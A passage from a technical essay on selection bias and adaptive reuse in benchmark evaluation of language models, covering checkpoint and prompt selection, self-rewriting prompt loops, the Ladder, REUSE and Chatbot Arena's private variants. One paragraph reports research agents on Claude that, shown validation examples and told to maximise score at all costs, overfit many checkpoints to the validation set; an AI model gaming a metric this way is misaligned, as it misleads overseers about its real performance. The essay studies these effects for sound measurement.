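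The 93.9% refers to the average value of the rules learned in the separate folds, which may all differ from the rule learned on the full data. No estimator's coverage exceeded 80% for the value of the true optimal rule. The learned rules were too far from the optimum, so even an accurate estimate of their value was below the optimal rule's value. There is less room for this error with a short list of candidates, because picking the worse of two similar checkpoints lowers the true score only slightly.

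The good result for cross-validation is also consistent with the warning about swapped halves. Montoya and colleagues require the learned rule to approach some fixed rule as the sample grows, and a tie violates that condition. Treatment effects in their simulation varied continuously between patients, so exact ties had probability zero.

The results look less favourable on their real data, from a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for 441 people with mental illness in the criminal justice system. The cross-validated estimate was that 61.4% would avoid re-arrest under the learned rule, 0.35 points below the estimate for giving everyone the therapy and 0.18 points below the estimate for giving it to no one, with intervals of about 6 to 7 points on either side. When options are this close, the choice may keep changing from fold to fold, and a developer could not rely on the cross-validated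 interval either.

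## Candidates shaped by the benchmark itself

Every method so far assumes the developer fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results. In practice, benchmark scores often influence which candidates exist. A developer may stop a training run or change its settings because of a score, or rewrite a prompt after reading the items the model failed. Developers may also leave losing candidates out of their reports, so readers don't know how many candidates there were.

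### Which guarantees fail

Stopping early does the least harm. Suppose a training run saves up to 20 checkpoints on a fixed schedule, and the developer stops after the eighth because the score has levelled off. The score affected how many checkpoints exist but didn't change any of them. The 20 checkpoints of the full run are therefore still a fixed list, and a simultaneous bound that counts all 20 remains valid. Since 12 of them were never scored, the developer can't estimate their correlation and should use the margin for 20 independent candidates, which is 5.7 points for scores near 70% on 500 items. The conditional bound fails because its cut-off assumes that the developer chose the highest scorer from a complete list.

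Changing the course of training is more serious. If the developer lowers the learning rate or changes the training data because of a score, the later checkpoints depend on the benchmark items. A fixed list of candidates would have to include every checkpoint that training could have produced under different scores. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 possible final checkpoints, which raises the margin to 8.0 points even if the developer reports only the final checkpoint.

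A developer who rewrites a prompt usually has no list of alternatives to count. After reading the failed items, the developer can write almost anything, including advice that helps only on those items. The new prompt's score on them is then a biased estimate of its true performance, so even the naive interval for a single rewritten prompt is invalid. Splitting the items does not help if the developer looks at the second half, rewrites the prompt and scores it there again. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues make SIREN's guarantee conditional on a frozen shortlist and separate items. Luedtke and van der Laan's online method can allow rewriting if each rewrite uses only items already scored and each recorded score comes from a later item.

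A simultaneous bound must count every candidate the developer tested, including losing candidates left unpublished. If a developer tests 27 equally good candidates with independent errors but computes the 95% bound for only the three it publishes, the bound covers the winner's true score with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%.

### A second round built from lucky answers

Rewriting can make a simultaneous bound fail even when the developer sees only total scores. Suppose a model can only guess on a benchmark of 500 yes-or-no questions. The developer tries 100 prompts, each of which produces independent guesses, so every prompt has a true score of 50%. About half the prompts score above 50% by luck, and those average about 51.8%. For the second round, the developer builds one new candidate that runs all the prompts that scored above 50% and gives their majority answer.

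Each lucky prompt was right on slightly more than half the items, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. We calculate that the new candidate scores about 60% on the benchmark on average. On fresh items, it is still guessing and scores 50%.

A simultaneous bound for 101 independent candidates subtracts 7.2 points, which gives about 52.8%. This bound exceeds the true score roughly nine times in ten, although it should do so at most once in twenty. It accounts for choosing the candidate with the largest error out of many, but it assumes that each candidate's error averages zero before selection. The new candidate's error averages 10 points because the developer built it from prompts that happened to match these answers.

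A valid list would contain the majority vote of every group of prompts the developer could have kept, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on the error of an average, gives a valid bound for that many candidates, but it subtracts 27 points from the measured score, so the developer could claim only that the true score is above 33%.

Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), Allouah and Duchi tested a version of it on real benchmarks.

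### Checkpoints and three kinds of noise

Developers commonly keep the checkpoint that scores best on the same data they use to report results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites the official training example for the machine-learning library PyTorch, which scores a validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, chose checkpoints by validation accuracy and reported results on the same items.

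Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so they tend to fail on the same items. If the errors of 20 equally good checkpoints have a correlation of 0.95, the best score on 500 items is 0.86 points too high on average, compared with 3.83 if the errors are independent. This bias is smaller than for two independent candidates, but near-ties are still typical. The standard error of the gap between two checkpoints' scores is 0.65 points, and neighbouring checkpoints may well differ by less than that.

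Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of choosing settings on the test set by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 settings, each including a random seed, and compared the setting with the best test score against the one with the best validation score. Choosing on the test set raised the reported score significantly on every task, though the increase was often small compared with other sources of variation. Tuning all the models on the test set hardly changed their ranking. This supports comparisons between models tuned in the same way, but their scores are still too high.

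Three kinds of randomness affect a checkpoint's score, and the corrections in earlier sections do not cover all of them.

- The draw of items is the noise that those corrections address directly.
- Random decoding adds noise that resampling items also covers, provided it is independent between items, because each mark already contains it. The true score is then an average over attempts.
- Training randomness means that another run with the same recipe would produce a different model. Resampling items does not cover it. For a claim about one particular checkpoint this does not matter, but a claim about the recipe needs several training runs.

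Decoding noise can remain even when the model always picks its most likely next word. Hu and Tang ran one such model repeatedly with the same instruction. Its answers differed between runs on up to 9.8% of 600 maths problems, and its accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%.

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints can reduce training noise. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines this with repeated answers to each item. If the checkpoints' random deviations were independent, averaging N of them would divide the variance by N. Neighbouring checkpoints probably deviate in similar ways, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller.

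They tested the method on their own model with 16.3 billion parameters. They used Kendall's tau to measure how steadily scores rose during training, where a tau of 1 means every checkpoint scored higher than the ones before it. Averaging four checkpoints raised tau on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On RACE, a reading test, it rose from 0.24 to 0.75, while on MMLU it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. A smoother curve can still be too high throughout if the sampled items happen to be easy.

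Averaging can remove selection bias if the developer decides before scoring to release the average of the last four checkpoints. There is then only one candidate, so the ordinary lower bound applies. Trying windows of 4, 8 and 12 checkpoints and keeping the best would reintroduce selection. The repeated answers in MaP also change what the score measures. Wang and colleagues count an item as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, which gives a higher figure than the single-attempt score.

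### A hundred prompts that act like three

Prompts for the same model can be nearly as similar to each other as checkpoints are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (preprint, August 2026) measures how far the best prompt's score exceeds its accuracy on fresh data when it is chosen from 1 to 100 prompts on 20 to 200 items. The data are four correctness matrices, which record whether each prompt answers each item correctly, for two small language models and three text-classification tasks. The gap reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 items on Subj, a task that involves telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

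The preprint estimates the effective number of candidates in two ways, from the correlations and from the observed overstatement. By both estimates, 105 to 111 prompts behave like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were especially alike, with an effective number only 1.7% to 4.1% of their count, compared with 14% to 24% for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases.

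The proposed correction puts the effective number into the formula for the largest of several independent errors. It had lower bias, lower squared error and better interval coverage than a correction based on the full count, which subtracted so much that it was worse than no correction. The proposed correction's squared error was no higher than that of the other methods tried, including cross-fitting and a bootstrap.

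The largest overstatement, 8.8 points, is hard to reconcile with these effective numbers. On 100 items, the standard error is at most 5 points, so the score of the best of 3.5 equally good independent candidates would be less than 5 points too high on average. Correcting for 3.5 candidates would therefore leave a large part of the 8.8 points. A developer who has the marks can bootstrap the simultaneous bound instead, which doesn't require estimating an effective number.

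The preprint also examines a live search with EvoPromptGA, which creates new prompts from high-scoring ones. On all three tasks, the measured bias fell within the 90% range predicted by resampling the stored matrices. Ordinary selection from a fixed pool may therefore explain most of the bias in that search, though the measured bias could easily fall within the range if the range is wide.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

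Rewriting can do much more damage when the benchmark is small. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages or solving maths problems, in loops of 20 rounds. In each round, the model received four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions. The loop scored them on a selection set that it reused in every round, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang measured the real gain on another 600 items that the loop never used.

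Hu and Tang fixed their main tests in advance and ran eight repetitions for each of four model-task combinations. The mistakes shown to the model came from separate items, so the selection set could influence the rewrites only through decisions to keep or reject them. After 20 rounds with 16 selection items, the final instruction still scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

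They also compared the measured overstatement of each accepted gain with their selection model's prediction. The prediction assumes fresh items in every round and takes the spread of real effects from earlier pilot runs. The table gives averages, in percentage points, for first-round replacements and for later replacements of an instruction already chosen on the same items.

| Selection items | First round, measured | First round, predicted | Later, measured | Later, predicted |
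|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The prediction for the first round is accurate on average but not for every task. For bank messages with 16 items, it was 7.0 points, but the measured overstatement was 12.9. Later replacements overstate their gains by less than a fresh set would imply. Hu and Tang suggest this is because luck has already inflated the current instruction's score on these items, and a new instruction must beat that score. The overstatements still accumulate over the rounds.

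The same problem affects existing prompt optimisers. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points in question classification, but the held-out gain was 19.2 points. For bank messages, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points.

A small audit corrects the average error. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 made by a loop with 16 selection items. The next table compares the audit with the loop's reported gain, in percentage points. The typical error is the root mean squared error.

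| Selection items | Loop's report, average error | Loop's report, typical error | 64-item audit, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 5.7 |
| 64 | +6.1 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 256 | +1.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

The audit was more accurate than the loop's own report on 16 or 64 items, but less accurate than its report on 256. The audit is still a better basis for a lower bound than the 256-item report, because its average error is close to zero and an ordinary standard error describes the remaining variation. The 256-item report has a bias that a standard error doesn't include. However, the typical error of a 64-item audit is about as large as many of the gains, so a useful bound needs a few hundred items.

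Hu and Tang also tried shrinking each accepted gain by a fraction estimated from the loop's own data. This removed most of the average bias without extra items, but with 16 selection items it left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. All candidates share the luck that accumulates on a reused set, so comparing them with one another cannot detect it.

### Limiting what the developer learns

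Two general defences against reuse, both from 2015, let developers submit new candidates in response to earlier results but limit what they learn about the hidden items.

The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on a hidden set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the developer gets back only the training score, which they already know. Otherwise the developer gets the hidden score with noise added. The noise masks the influence of any single item, which makes it hard to fit later candidates to the hidden set.

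The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, tracks only the best score so far. If a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, its rounded score replaces the displayed one. Otherwise the developer learns only that the submission did not beat the previous best by that margin. Allouah and Duchi explain that accurately scoring k adaptive submissions can require a number of items that grows like √k, while tracking only the best score requires a number that grows like log k, as for a fixed list.

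Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter Ladder that returns only "improved" or "not improved". They allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. Each pattern of Ladder answers leads to one model, whatever the items are. The model that makes the seventh improvement therefore comes from a fixed list of about 14 million, and a bound for that many candidates is valid. With 5,000 items, the simple form of their 95% interval extends 2.4 points on either side for the first improving model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 500 items, the same formula gives 7.5 and 14.9 points.

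They gave this feedback to research agents running on Claude, which trained models on eight datasets. The resulting models did at least as well on held-out data as those from agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the interval extended 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points. Agents with full scores did not noticeably overfit either. But when Bertran and colleagues let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on validation than on held-out data.

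Older benchmarks have also withstood reuse better than the worst-case theory suggests. Recht and colleagues collected new test items for two image benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But Fregonara and colleagues report that differences between the old and new items explain most of the drop, and the ranking of models held. These test sets contain thousands of items, though, and Hu and Tang's results show how much worse the effects of reuse can be with only 16 items.

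Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turned restricted feedback into a lower bound for a self-improving system. Their method, REUSE, compares up to K new versions with the current one in each round and tells the search only which version it promoted, if any. Each comparison uses the same coin-toss test as Chen and Li's. In round t, after p earlier promotions, a comparison may use an error probability of

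α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the total permitted error and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds. The count of rounds and versions covers every history that could have led to this comparison. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion is a real improvement.

REUSE also uses part of each error allowance to compute a lower bound on the promoted version's gain, and adds up these bounds over the run. A developer could get a valid lower bound on the final system's score by adding this total to a lower bound on the starting system's score, with the permitted error divided between the two.

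The threshold a new version must meet rises quickly over the rounds. Suppose a new version and the current one disagree on 42 of 500 items, each round tests four versions, and half of each allowance goes to the test. With α = 5%, the new version must win 31 of those 42 items in the first round, a lead of 4.0 points. In the tenth round, after two promotions, it must win 39, a lead of 7.2 points.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in searches of 200 rounds for a better classifier of forest types. With 2,000 evaluation items, promoting the best-scoring version whenever it beat the current one led to 75 false promotions in 30 runs, 19% of all promotions. REUSE made none and improved the classifier by almost as much, 7.02 points compared with 7.04. An ordinary Bonferroni correction also made no false promotions, but it gained only 2.35 points, and its guarantee does not cover adaptive candidates.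 The main advantage of REUSE over Bonferroni in this test was therefore that it detected real improvements better, probably because it allows more error in early rounds.

These defences weaken when a leaderboard reports several scores. Allouah and Duchi prove that if users can weight the tasks as they like, a number of tasks proportional to log k can bring back the √k requirement. In their attack, random rules send each item to one of two language models, and a majority vote combines the rules that the feedback favours. They tested the attack on four benchmarks with 2,048 or 32,768 submissions. When the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, the combined system ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw task scores for every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten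 on all tasks. The attack shows that this can happen, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development comes close to it.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Restricted feedback offers no protection if providers can hide their submissions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some providers test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Besides the 27 private variants Meta tested before Llama 4, they counted 16 more on the site's separate image leaderboard.

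They also tested the practice by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, that 17-point gap can only be luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though that gap may include a real difference in quality.

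Shared luck reduces the selection bias less here than on a fixed benchmark, because each variant faces its own prompts and voters. From the margins that Singh and colleagues observed, we calculate that the best score among 27 equally good variants with independent errors would be about 21 points too high on average. The gain in their simulation of private testing is less certain. They report about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, and both figures include real differences between variants.

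Private testing also lets providers collect users' prompts and train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. If the test prompts were not in the training data, the gain is real for new prompts of the same kind, and an ordinary confidence interval for it would be valid. The gain would still be poor evidence of how well the model does on other kinds of tasks.

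Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every variant's score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three per provider at a time. Publishing the scores would let readers count the candidates and compute a simultaneous bound. But even with a complete list, that bound would not be valid if a provider used earlier results to design later variants.
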